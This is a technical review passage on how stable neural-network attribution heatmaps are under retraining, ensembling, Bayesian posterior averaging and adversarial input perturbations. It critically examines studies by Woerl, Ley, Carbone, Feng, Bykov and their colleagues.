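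Initialisation may still matter. If any early difference between two runs is enough to lead them to different solutions, removing one source of randomness does little while another remains. Apicella and colleagues separated the sources more fully by training pools of 100 networks in which only the starting weights, only the batch order or only the dropout masks varied, plus a pool in which all three did. On three tabular data sets, varying the starting weights generally gave the lowest top-k agreement. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, agreement differed less between the sources.

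Fixing every seed would make the heatmap exactly repeatable on the same hardware and software. But the heatmap would still be an arbitrary one out of many, and repeating it would hide the variation between them.

Architecture also affects stability. Woerl and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, 20 for each combination of depth (one to four layers) and width (4 to 128 channels). Deeper networks had lower ratios, and adding ReLU or max-pooling lowered the ratios sharply. Shallow linear networks were by far the most stable. Their losses are convex, so different runs can't end in separate local optima.

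Wider networks had higher ratios, roughly in proportion to the square root of the width, the same rate as for averaging independent networks. Making every layer four times as wide or averaging four separate networks should therefore double the ratio, but in a deep network averaging takes less compute. The work done by a convolutional layer grows with the number of input channels times the number of output channels, so the wider network needs about 16 times as much compute as the original, while four separate networks need four times as much.

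The advice to use wider networks may not apply to other kinds of data. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) found more consistent attributions with smaller layers in networks that combine several types of biological measurement. The paper speculates that this is because a small network has less capacity to exploit irrelevant features. However, the smaller networks' predictions were unstable. A design with a larger second network made stable predictions, but its attributions improved little.

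### Averaging independently trained networks

A ratio of 0.59 implies a similarity of only 0.26 between the maps of two single networks, by the formula derived earlier. If two teams each averaged 30 networks, the similarity of their maps should be about 0.91. The same calculation for other methods, using the ratios for ResNet18 on Imagenette, gives:

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | 1 run each | 10 runs each | 30 runs each |
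|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These are predictions, since Woerl and colleagues did not train two separate sets of 30 and compare the averages. The ratios are averages over many images, and some images will do worse. Still, judging from the table, one Grad-CAM map should be more repeatable than an average of ten gradient maps, even if the ReLU accounts for part of the difference. It also takes less computation, so it may be a good alternative when a coarse map is enough.

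When a paper reports only the similarity of single networks, the formula can be rewritten to start from there. If two single maps have an average similarity of $c$, two averages of $n$ maps should have a similarity of about

$$c_n = \frac{n\,c}{1 + (n-1)\,c}$$

Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. The same formula predicts how much more closely gradients agree when they are averaged over more networks. On German Credit, the gradients of two networks had a Pearson correlation of 0.28. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.66 between averages of 5 networks, 0.80 for 10 and 0.89 for 20.

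Black and colleagues tested ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 20 networks. For each input, they averaged the members' gradients for the class that won the majority vote, then compared these averages between ensembles. Shared members would have inflated the similarity, but the pools were large enough that no two ensembles of the same size had to share any. They report that ensembling doubled agreement on key measures, on average across the data sets, and describe the rise as linear in the number of networks. The rise can't stay linear, because a correlation can't exceed 1, and the formula predicts that most of the gain comes from the first few networks.

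They also propose selective ensembles, which decline to classify an input unless the vote is lopsided enough to pass a statistical test. With ten networks and a 5% threshold, the vote has to be at least 9 to 1. (Five networks are never enough, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625.) On German Credit, selective ensembles increased the agreement between explanations further. But the ensembles of ten abstained on 29% of inputs, so part of that increase comes from leaving out the hardest cases.

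Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest experiment of this kind, in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*. They trained 1,000 small networks on each of five financial data sets, changing only the initial weights, then drew 50 ensembles with no members in common and compared all 1,225 pairs. On GMSC, a data set for predicting financial distress, the typical chance that two explanations had the same top five features with the same signs rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for large plain ensembles.

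Other data sets needed far more networks. On HELOC, a home-equity loan data set, the chance of an exact match was about zero for single networks and only about 40% for plain ensembles of 12. The gain from averaging also depends on how strict the measure is. With SmoothGrad on HELOC, two plain averages, each of four networks, had a signed top-5 agreement of 0.81, but all five features and signs matched in only 25% of comparisons. A user who sees a ranked list of five reasons for a decision would usually notice a change.

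### Adding noise to the weights of one network

Training a dozen networks per explanation takes a lot of compute, so Ley and colleagues looked for methods that need only a few. One is to add Gaussian noise to the weights or biases of one layer many times and average the resulting networks. This resembles sampling from a posterior around one solution, and of these experiments it comes closest to testing posterior averaging across repeated training runs.

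Researchers tested local averaging on 24 networks per data set. On HELOC, averaging input gradients over 20 random draws of noise added to the first layer's biases raised their signed top-5 agreement from about 0.62 to 0.74, with almost no loss of accuracy. Each average used only one trained network, so here local averaging alone clearly made explanations steadier under retraining. In most cases, adding noise to later layers did not help.

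The second method finds a curved path between the weights of two trained networks along which the loss stays low, then averages networks sampled from that path. Adding noise to each sampled network can combine the two methods. The table gives the signed top-5 agreement of SmoothGrad explanations. Every average starts from four trained networks.

| Data set (features) | Single network | Plain average | With weight noise | With paths | With both |
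|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (23) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| German Credit (70) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Adult Income (6) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Default Credit (90) | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GMSC (10) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

In every row, plain averaging of four independently trained networks accounts for more than half of the total gain over a single network. For exact matches of the top five on HELOC, it accounts for less than half. Matches rise from 6% to 25% with plain averaging, and then to 55% with both methods added. The additions don't always help. With DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, the path method did worse than plain averaging on German Credit (0.77 against 0.80).

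The weight-noise result is weak evidence for posterior averaging because the noise was not chosen to match a posterior. A Laplace approximation lets a weight vary more where the data constrain it less, whereas this method uses the same amount of noise for every weight in the layer. Ley and colleagues set that amount to make explanations as similar as possible while lowering test accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the method should be expected to do well on agreement.

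Their plots show that as the noise increases, agreement can keep rising even while test accuracy falls. This is probably because heavy noise averages out the local detail of the network's function. If the noise in a ReLU unit's bias is much larger than the unit's usual input, the unit is active about half the time whatever the input is, and the average gradient hardly depends on the input. Different networks may well agree on the broad trend that is left, but that trend no longer describes how any of them treats a particular applicant.

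This also makes it hard to use the result to estimate how much variation lies within basins and how much lies between them, which the earlier variance calculation depended on. Noise averaging could be removing accidental differences in where each run stopped, or replacing each network with a smoother one. Only the first effect would carry over to a well-fitted posterior.

### How fair are the comparisons?

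None of these experiments used the same amount of computation for the methods being compared. Woerl and colleagues compared one network with 30, and Black and colleagues compared one with up to 20. Ley and colleagues matched the number of trained networks within each ensemble comparison, but not the computation per explanation. For HELOC, they made 100 noisy copies of each network and used 50 noisy inputs for SmoothGrad, so an explanation from four networks takes 200 gradients without weight noise and 20,000 with it.

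Computing gradients for 100 posterior draws may be acceptable for a small network on 23 features, where each gradient takes almost no compute, but it might not be for a large image classifier. A fair test should also compare the draws with a single network given 100 gradient computations. SmoothGrad is the obvious way to use those computations, but it doesn't look very effective. In Woerl and colleagues' experiments, adding it to integrated gradients only changed the ratio for ResNet18 on Imagenette from 0.70 to 0.68. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input, while most of the variation between runs comes from the weights.

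The single-network baselines are not strictly MAP explanations either. Ley and colleagues trained without weight decay or dropout to make the networks differ as much as possible. Without weight decay, the weights keep their random starting values in directions that the data don't constrain, as the weight of the always-zero feature did.

This probably affects German Credit and Default Credit the most. Their categorical features are one-hot encoded, so the columns for each feature always add up to one. If the weights on those columns all shift by the same amount, a bias can cancel the shift, so the data cannot determine it. Single networks agreed least on these two data sets, but these also have the most features, which makes agreement harder. With weight decay, the single networks might have agreed more and the benefit of averaging might have looked smaller.

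Apicella and colleagues did use weight decay, at the common setting of 0.0001, and their networks still disagreed, so the disagreement isn't just a product of unusual training. But they compared only single networks and did not average any explanations, so their experiment can't show how much averaging would improve on a proper MAP baseline.

### Testing a posterior over repeated training

A direct test would be to train perhaps 20 networks with different seeds, fit a Laplace, dropout or variational posterior for each, and compute a MAP explanation and a posterior-averaged explanation for every test input. If the posterior averages agreed across seeds more than the MAP explanations did, posterior averaging would be more stable under retraining. The comparison should also include an ensemble that uses the same total compute.

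A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that compares posterior-averaged and MAP explanations across training runs, though one may well exist. Several related papers measure something else. Carbone and colleagues compare Bayesian and deterministic networks under adversarial attacks on the input. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) proposes a measure of repeatability for attributions of a network's uncertainty, including under Monte Carlo dropout. The measure is the average cosine or rank similarity between attributions computed for the same input with different seeds. Under dropout, it reflects the sampling error from using a finite number of masks. A high score would mean that enough masks were drawn, but retraining could still change the attribution map completely.

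The closest study is by Chen and colleagues, on a classifier for faults in mains voltage. It evaluates MAP explanations, Laplace approximations, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles in the same way. Its stated aims concern how well explanations locate the fault, how faithful they are to the classifier, how their spread responds to noise and how much computation they need, but not agreement between retrained classifiers. The method is meant for a classifier already in service, which an operator would not want to retrain.

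The design of their Laplace method gives some idea of what a retraining test would find. For the full network, they replace the logits with a linear approximation in the weights:

$$\tilde{z}(x; w) = z(x; \hat{w}) + J(x)\,(w - \hat{w})$$

where $z(x; \hat{w})$ are the trained network's logits and $J(x)$ is their derivative with respect to the weights. The draws centre on $\hat{w}$, so the second term averages to zero, and the mean logit is exactly the trained network's logit for every input. If they applied occlusion to logits and averaged the raw maps, the result would be the MAP explanation, as it is for gradient methods under last-layer Laplace.

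They apply it to probabilities instead, then take absolute values and rescale each map before combining the draws. Their averaged map can differ from the MAP explanation only because these steps are nonlinear. There is no obvious reason for such steps to make the explanations of two separately trained networks much more similar. The weight-noise results suggest that a Laplace method could improve more on the MAP explanation if it ran the actual network at each sampled weight setting.

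Variational inference may well do worse, given how much its accuracy depended on the seed in one of Saran and colleagues' genomics tasks.

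## Are Bayesian explanations steadier when the input is perturbed?

Researchers have tested posterior averaging more directly against changes to the input than against retraining. In the main study, Carbone and colleagues altered images slightly and found that the heatmaps of Bayesian networks changed less than those of ordinary networks. The paper gives a good geometric reason to expect this, but the proof has a gap, and weaknesses in the experiments leave the size of the advantage uncertain.

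### How averaging can cancel unwanted slopes

Nearly all possible combinations of pixel values look like static. The geometric argument assumes that real images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Training fixes the network's output on this surface, and therefore its slope along it, but hardly constrains the slope in directions that leave the surface. Those arbitrary slopes make the network easy to attack and appear in gradient heatmaps as if they were relevant.

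Suppose the training inputs all lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and a linear classifier has the logit $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. As with the two identical pixels earlier, the data determine only the sum of the weights, say 2. One network might have the weights $(5, -3)$ and another $(-3, 5)$, and both give the input $(1, 1)$ a logit of 2. An attacker who knows the first network changes the input to $(0.7, 1.3)$. The first network's logit falls to −0.4, which flips the label, while the second network's rises to 4.4. The mean logit stays at 2 because the average weights are $(1, 1)$, so the two networks' slopes across the line cancel.

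This attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every feature by a fixed amount $\delta$ in whichever direction increases the loss $L$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \delta\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(x, w)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger version that takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within a set limit.

Theorem IV.1 in the paper extends the cancellation to neural networks. If $\nabla_x^{\perp} f$ is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data surface, then at every point $x$ on the surface

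$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\left[\nabla_x^{\perp} f(x; w)\right] = 0$$

The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, infinite data, an uninformative prior (one that favours no weight setting over another) and full convergence, meaning that the network matches the true function everywhere on the surface. The proof has three steps:

1. A smooth function on the surface can be extended to the surrounding space with any perpendicular slope. So for a trained network with perpendicular slope $v$ at $x$, there is another function that agrees with it everywhere on the surface but has slope $-v$.
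2. An infinitely wide network can represent this second function, so some weight setting $w'$ produces it.
3. The settings $w$ and $w'$ fit the data equally well and the prior does not distinguish them, so they have the same posterior density and their slopes cancel.

The third step is incomplete because it finds an opposite for each weight setting but doesn't account for how much of weight space has each slope. If the settings with slope $+1$ fill three times as much of weight space as those with slope $-1$, the average slope is $+0.5$, even though every setting has an opposite. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two sets must have equal measure. It also says that the cancellation was only a conjecture in the paper that first proposed it, *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based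 Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020).

The uninformative prior is also a problem because the average slope may not exist under it. A flat prior over unbounded weights doesn't integrate to one, and neither does the posterior in directions that the data don't constrain. A Gaussian prior centred on zero avoids this, as it did for the weight of the always-zero feature.

### A proof for flat surfaces

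Bortolussi and colleagues prove a narrower result without these problems. An infinitely wide network with independent Gaussian priors on its weights behaves like a Gaussian process, whose posterior mean at $x$ is a weighted sum of the similarities $K(x, x_i)$ between $x$ and the training inputs. In the simplest case, the similarity depends on a dot product, $K(x, x_i) = g(x \cdot x_i)$, and its slope in a direction $v$ is

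$$g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i)$$

If the data lie on a flat surface through the origin and $v$ is perpendicular to it, then $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every training input. Each term is then zero, so the slope of the mean is also zero, regardless of the size of the data set.

Images do not lie on a flat surface, though. For example, averaging an image of a 3 with an image of a 7 gives a blur rather than a digit. The smallest flat surface containing every MNIST digit probably excludes little more than changes to the pixels that are always black, so the proof covers few of the directions in which an attacker could change an image. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces if nearby training points have most of the influence on a prediction, but they do not prove it.

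The result also doesn't give averaging an advantage over a true MAP estimate. In the example with $x_1 = x_2$, a Gaussian prior puts the MAP estimate at $(1, 1)$, which has no slope across the line either. Averaging has no advantage in Gaussian process regression either, because a Gaussian's mean is also its peak. It does have an advantage over networks that keep arbitrary slopes after training, as many ordinary networks do.

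Bortolussi and colleagues found some evidence that the cancellation happens in finite networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer on data from the line $x_1 = x_2$. The average slope perpendicular to this line was much smaller for networks sampled by HMC than for ordinary networks, and it shrank as the networks got wider. The slopes of the individual samples did not vanish, so a single draw from the posterior would not have this benefit.

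Even perfect cancellation would not guarantee a stable heatmap, because the theorem only covers the gradient on the surface, and an attacked image usually lies off it. Suppose the averaged logit is $x_1 + 10x_2^2$ and the data all have $x_2 = 0$. At $(1, 0)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$, with no perpendicular part, as the theorem requires. At $(1, 0.2)$, a small step off the surface, the gradient is $(1, 4)$, so the top-ranked feature changes from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

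### How much the heatmaps changed

Carbone and colleagues' overlap score for the $k$ most relevant pixels before and after an attack is

$$\frac{|\mathrm{Top}_k(R(x; w)) \cap \mathrm{Top}_k(R(\tilde{x}; w))|}{k}$$

They call this LRP robustness, after the attribution method they use. They trained convolutional networks with variational inference and fully connected networks with HMC on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and paired each with an ordinary network of the same architecture. They attacked 500 test images from each data set and used 10, 50 or 100 posterior samples.

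These networks only loosely match the theorem's assumptions. Their hidden layers had 512 or 1,024 units, and the variational networks trained for 5 epochs on MNIST and 15 on Fashion-MNIST. The HMC chains took 10 steps per iteration, compared with 70,248 in Izmailov and colleagues' run. A smaller network may need fewer steps, but it is hard to know how close these samples came to the true posterior.

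The paper shows most of its results as plots, but it gives exact scores for one MNIST digit. An FGSM attack on this digit did not change the label under either kind of network. The top 30% of pixels in the heatmaps before and after the attack had an overlap of 0.46 for the ordinary network and 0.68 for the Bayesian network. Two random selections would overlap by 0.30 on average, so the ordinary network did only moderately better than chance. The first version of the paper has a similar example using the 100 most relevant pixels, with scores of 0.58 for the ordinary network and 0.93 for the Bayesian network, and a chance level of 0.13.

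The first version describes the Bayesian scores across the 500 images as very close to 1 on both data sets. The ordinary networks scored very low, especially on the top ten pixels. More posterior samples gave higher scores. Heatmaps for the hidden layers were also stable with HMC but more variable with variational inference.

The improvement was modest on CIFAR-10, where the test used a 20-layer residual network, a variational posterior and 100 samples. This is probably because the network matched the true function less closely, since colour photographs vary much more than digits. But CIFAR-10 is the most realistic of the three data sets, so the large gains on the other two may not carry over to the networks people want to explain.

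Carbone and colleagues also compared Bayesian networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from attacked images. Again they found the Bayesian heatmaps more stable. With 500 images in each group, their rank test can detect very small differences. A result is significant at the 5% level if a random Bayesian score beats a random score from the other group about 53% of the time, so we can't tell much about the size of the gain from significance alone.

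### Averaged heatmaps or averaged scores?

The paper's text describes the Bayesian heatmap as the average of the sampled networks' heatmaps, but its formula for the Bayesian score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\left[\frac{|\mathrm{Top}_k(R(x; w)) \cap \mathrm{Top}_k(R(\tilde{x}; w))|}{k}\right]$$

This averages the overlaps of the individual networks, which can give a very different answer from computing the overlap of the averaged heatmap. Suppose an attack changes network A's heatmap from $(5, 0, 4)$ to $(0, 5, 4)$ and network B's from $(0, 5, 4)$ to $(5, 0, 4)$. The top pixel changes in both networks, so the average overlap for $k = 1$ is 0. The averaged heatmap is $(2.5, 2.5, 4)$ before and after the attack, so its overlap is 1.

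If the experiments followed the formula, each network's heatmap entered the score separately, so cancellation between networks could not explain the high scores. A more likely cause would be that the attack targets the whole set of networks and is therefore less effective against each one. However, the scores rose with more samples, which suggests that the experiments averaged the heatmaps rather than the overlaps. Averaging more overlaps would make the score more precise but not systematically higher. This isn't conclusive, because the attack may also have changed with the number of samples.

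Averaging heatmaps does have one guarantee that needs no infinite network. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert \bar{R}(x) - \bar{R}(\tilde{x}) \rVert \le \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \lVert R(x; w^{(s)}) - R(\tilde{x}; w^{(s)}) \rVert$$

The averaged map never moves further than the sampled maps do on average. This holds for every perturbed input $\tilde{x}$, including one designed to change the averaged map as much as possible. But the bound limits only the distance moved, and because the averaged map is often fainter than the sampled ones, a smaller shift can still change the ranking of more of its pixels. The bound is also relative to posterior samples, whose heatmaps may be less stable than those of an ordinary trained network.

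### Do steadier heatmaps just reflect steadier predictions?

If Bayesian networks resist attacks, their heatmaps might be stable only because their predictions are stable. To check this, Carbone and colleagues compared each image's overlap score with its softmax robustness, which is 1 minus the largest change in any class probability.

In ordinary networks, the stability of the heatmap was largely unrelated to the stability of the prediction, and heatmaps changed a lot even when the prediction barely moved. In Bayesian networks, the two were strongly positively correlated, and the correlation grew with the number of posterior samples. Carbone and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks that do change a Bayesian heatmap follow real changes in the underlying function along the data surface.

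The correlation could also be an artifact of failed attacks. If an attack fails for technical reasons and leaves the image nearly unchanged, both the prediction and the heatmap will look stable. A mixture of failed and successful attacks would then produce the same correlation.

### The dispute over attacks on Bayesian networks

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks kept most of their accuracy on MNIST under FGSM and PGD attacks. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, also found a large advantage for Bayesian networks, but they designed their attacks against an ordinary network. That test is much easier because the attacks don't exploit the Bayesian network's own weaknesses.

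In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) checked the published code behind several of these claims and found errors that had weakened the attacks. After they corrected the errors, accuracy under PGD on MNIST fell from a reported 97.0% to 2.2% for HMC, and from a reported 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference.

One error was numerical. If the top logit exceeds the others by 110, for example, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, so the gradient of the loss becomes zero and FGSM doesn't change the image. The code also applied the softmax function twice, which distorts the gradient. And it averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' losses, whereas a stronger attack uses the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction.

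Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks. The table gives the accuracy of a four-layer convolutional network on clean images and under a 40-step PGD attack.

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
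| Variational inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |

The Bayesian networks did no better than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network scored between 4% and 6% under PGD attack whether it was trained normally, with variational inference or with dropout.

Bortolussi and colleagues report an advantage for Bayesian networks. The journal accepted their paper in March 2024, shortly before Feng and colleagues' *Attacking Bayes* appeared, so it isn't a reply. Bortolussi and colleagues used perturbations of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST, while Feng and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.1. Perturbation size probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Feng and colleagues also tried smaller perturbations and still found no significant difference.

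Bortolussi and colleagues also tried an attack that estimates the network's gradients from its outputs on slightly altered images. Bayesian networks resisted this attack better too. But the attack could fail for the same numerical reason, since probabilities that have rounded to exactly 1 and 0 don't change when the image changes slightly.

Feng and colleagues have the stronger case on finite networks, because a successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable, while a failed one may just have been a poor attack. Their results are compatible with the theory for infinite networks, which they don't dispute. As Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge, FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny average gradient can still guide an effective attack if its sign is informative.

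### What this means for heatmaps

Feng and colleagues did not examine the code for the heatmap experiments, so those results may not have the same errors. But the paper's formula for attacking a Bayesian network averages the gradients, which weakens the attack. If some gradients were also exactly zero, FGSM would have left those images unchanged, and their heatmaps would have had a perfect overlap of 1.

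Carbone and colleagues provide better evidence by attacking the heatmaps directly. One kind of attack lowers the relevance of the pixels that originally ranked highest. Another makes the heatmap resemble that of a different image while keeping the prediction nearly constant. Neither uses the gradient of the loss, so they avoid the problem of that gradient rounding to zero. The Bayesian heatmaps were more stable under these attacks as well. However, the attacks ran for only ten steps, and a longer attack might have narrowed the gap.

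Posterior averaging probably makes heatmaps somewhat more stable on small, simple images, but there is little reason to trust the near-perfect scores. Adding the same random noise to the images for both kinds of network would be a useful further test, because it would measure the heatmaps' stability under ordinary disturbances without depending on the quality of an attack.

### Stable under perturbation, unstable under retraining

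None of this shows whether a heatmap would stay similar if the network were retrained. The scores Carbone and colleagues plot vary over test images, not training runs.

Like the earlier toy classifier, a linear network has the same input gradient for every input, so its overlap score is always 1. But if one training run produces the weights $(5, -3)$ and the next produces $(-3, 5)$, the top feature changes from feature 1 to feature 2. Sampling closely around each solution would not remove the disagreement between runs.

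An explanation can also stay the same under retraining while a small change to the input reverses its ranking of the features. Suppose a classifier has a single weight $w$ and the logit $w x_1 x_2$. With weight decay, its loss has only one minimum, so every training run that converges finds the same $w$ and gives the same heatmap for a given input. If $w$ is positive, the input gradient $(w x_2, w x_1)$ is larger for feature 2 at $(1.1, 1)$ and for feature 1 at $(1, 1.1)$.

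## What does the spread of explanations add to their average?

Suppose ten networks drawn from the posterior all classify an input the same way. Five rely only on feature 1 and have explanation scores of (1, 0), while the other five rely only on feature 2 and have scores of (0, 1). The posterior-averaged explanation is (0.5, 0.5), which matches none of the ten networks' explanations.

For attribution methods that are linear in the function, (0.5, 0.5) is still the right explanation of the averaged prediction. But a reader would probably conclude that the classifier combines the two features, and ten networks that each combined them equally would have the same average. The standard deviation distinguishes the two cases because it is 0.5 per feature when the networks split and zero when they agree.

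However, statistics computed one feature at a time can't distinguish some sets of explanations. If five networks gave (1, 1) and five gave (0, 0), each feature would have the same mean, standard deviation and percentiles as if five had given (1, 0) and five (0, 1). To distinguish these cases, a summary has to keep each network's map whole, as clustering does.

| Sampled maps | Mean | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Clusters |
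|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Half (1, 1), half (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) and (0, 0) |
| All (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) only |

### Percentile maps and clusters

Bykov and colleagues summarise the sampled heatmaps with pixel-wise percentiles. They call the 5th percentile map the Intersection, because a pixel that is positive there has positive relevance in about 95% of the draws. The 95th percentile map is the Union, where a pixel is positive if more than about 5% of the draws give it positive relevance. If a pixel's scores are roughly Gaussian across draws, with standard deviation $\sigma_R(x)$, then

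$$\text{Intersection} \approx \bar{R}(x) - 1.64\,\sigma_R(x), \qquad \text{Union} \approx \bar{R}(x) + 1.64\,\sigma_R(x)$$

A further map, UAI+, combines the draws into one picture of how often each pixel matters. It divides all the sampled maps by the largest relevance found in any of them, then counts how many draws put a pixel above a small threshold, which they set at 0.05. (Their formula gives the share of draws below the threshold, but their pictures colour the most important pixels red, so they must be showing the share above it.)

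A percentile map can mislead someone who reads it as an explanation of a network. In the example where the networks split, each network's two scores add up to 1. The average keeps this total, but the Intersection's scores add up to 0 and the Union's to 2. An LRP-0 map divides a network's output among the pixels, but a percentile map made from such maps does not divide up any network's output.

Extreme percentiles are also harder to estimate than the mean. With 100 draws of a Gaussian score, the standard error of the 5th percentile is about 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the mean. Making the percentile map as repeatable as the average would therefore take about 4.5 times as many draws. In an ensemble of five networks, the 5th percentile is roughly the lowest score.

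To find groups among the sampled maps, Bykov and colleagues use a method called SpRAy, which other researchers designed for comparing the explanations of many different images. Here it compares many explanations of one image:

1. Rescale each map and shrink it by averaging neighbouring pixels, so that small shifts in detail matter less.
2. Link each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, which turns the sample into a graph.
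3. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes how well connected the graph is. The number of eigenvalues near zero, before the first big jump, suggests how many clusters there are.
4. Assign the maps to clusters with the k-means algorithm, then average the maps within each cluster.

The share of maps in a cluster measures how strong that cluster's strategy is. For one image of trousers from Fashion-MNIST, the method sorted the maps from a small dropout network into seven clusters, which emphasised different parts of the trousers.

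The seven clusters need not correspond to modes of the posterior. Bykov and colleagues make this point in the journal version of their paper, although their preprint came close to treating the clusters as modes. The caution is justified because every draw in this example came from one trained network, whose convolutional dropout layers switch off whole feature maps at random. If two of those feature maps dominate an explanation, their four on-off combinations could easily produce four clusters, with sizes that depend on the dropout rate. Clusters from a deep ensemble would be better evidence of separate solutions, though their sizes would reflect how often training reaches each solution rather than its posterior probability.

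### Finding digits and tumour cells

Bykov and colleagues' main numerical test measures localisation, or how well a map picks out the object in the image. They placed MNIST digits on random backgrounds from CIFAR photographs, so only the digit carried information about the label. They trained three versions of the same small convolutional architecture, one as a deep ensemble, one with a Laplace approximation and one with dropout. For each of 10,000 test images, they computed 100 LRP-ε maps per method.

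They used two measures. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen digit pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen background pixel, so chance is 0.5. Mass accuracy is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the digit. Random maps had a mass accuracy of 0.25, which suggests that the digit region covers about a quarter of the image. Each table cell gives the AUC followed by the mass accuracy. The baseline is the map at the mean weights, so an ensemble has no baseline.

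| Map | Ensemble | Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0.54 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.92 |
| Average | 0.50 / 0.94 | 0.50 / 0.85 | 0.51 / 0.91 |
| Intersection (5th percentile) | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.99 |
| Union (95th percentile) | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| UAI+ | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.94 |

Averaging did not improve localisation here. With Laplace and dropout, the average map had a slightly lower AUC than the baseline and almost the same mass accuracy. The Union had by far the highest AUC, and Bykov and colleagues conclude that it better shows everything the network has learned about the object.

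A less flattering explanation is that LRP may give the digit's pixels large scores of both signs and the background scores near zero. About half of the digit's pixels would then rank above the background and half below it. This would explain why the average maps have an AUC near 0.5, as a useless map would, even though they put 85% to 94% of their positive relevance on the digit.

Suppose every pixel has a mean score of zero, but the scores have a standard deviation of 1 across draws for digit pixels and 0.1 for background pixels. The 95th percentile is about 1.64 on the digit and 0.16 on the background, so the Union has a perfect AUC of 1. The 5th percentiles are −1.64 and −0.16, so the Intersection has an AUC of 0. The Union finds the digit only because scores vary more there, even though the networks don't consistently give any pixel a positive or negative score.

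The real results look much like this. For all three methods, the AUCs of the Union and the Intersection add up to between 1.01 and 1.04, as they would if the ranking came almost entirely from the spread. The paper doesn't report a simple control, the AUC for the absolute value of a single network's map, which also ignores sign. If that AUC were also about 0.86, the Union's advantage would have little to do with the posterior.

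Under Laplace, the Intersection's mass accuracy averages 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.41 across images, which is what one would expect if about 78% of images scored 1 and the rest scored 0. The most likely reason is that more than a fifth of the Intersection maps had no positive relevance. When a map does have positive relevance, nearly all of it seems to be on the digit.

The second test used tissue from 200 lung-cancer cases. Bykov and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network with dropout on 17,884 image patches to detect cancer, and it classified 87% of the test patches correctly. Pathologists had marked individual cancer cells in some of the patches, and the AUC measures how well each map picks out those cells.

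| Map | AUC |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.653 |
| Average | 0.664 |
| 1st percentile | 0.596 |
| 5th percentile | 0.614 |
| 25th percentile | 0.654 |
| 50th percentile (median) | 0.682 |
| 75th percentile | 0.703 |
| 95th percentile | 0.718 |
| 99th percentile | 0.720 |

Spread alone can't explain these results, because even the 1st percentile map did better than chance. The median, which has no spread added to it, still beat the baseline by 0.028, and moving to the 99th percentile added another 0.038. The average beat the baseline by only 0.010, while the AUCs of individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.17. That gain is hard to interpret without a paired comparison on the same images.

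Bykov and colleagues suggest that pathologists could use low percentiles to find the tissue most likely to be cancerous and high percentiles for screening, where missing a small tumour is the worse mistake. They have not tested this with pathologists.

### Localisation is not faithfulness

A map can localise an object perfectly without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what the network used. A hand-drawn outline of the digit would have an AUC of 1, even though someone could draw it without looking at the network.

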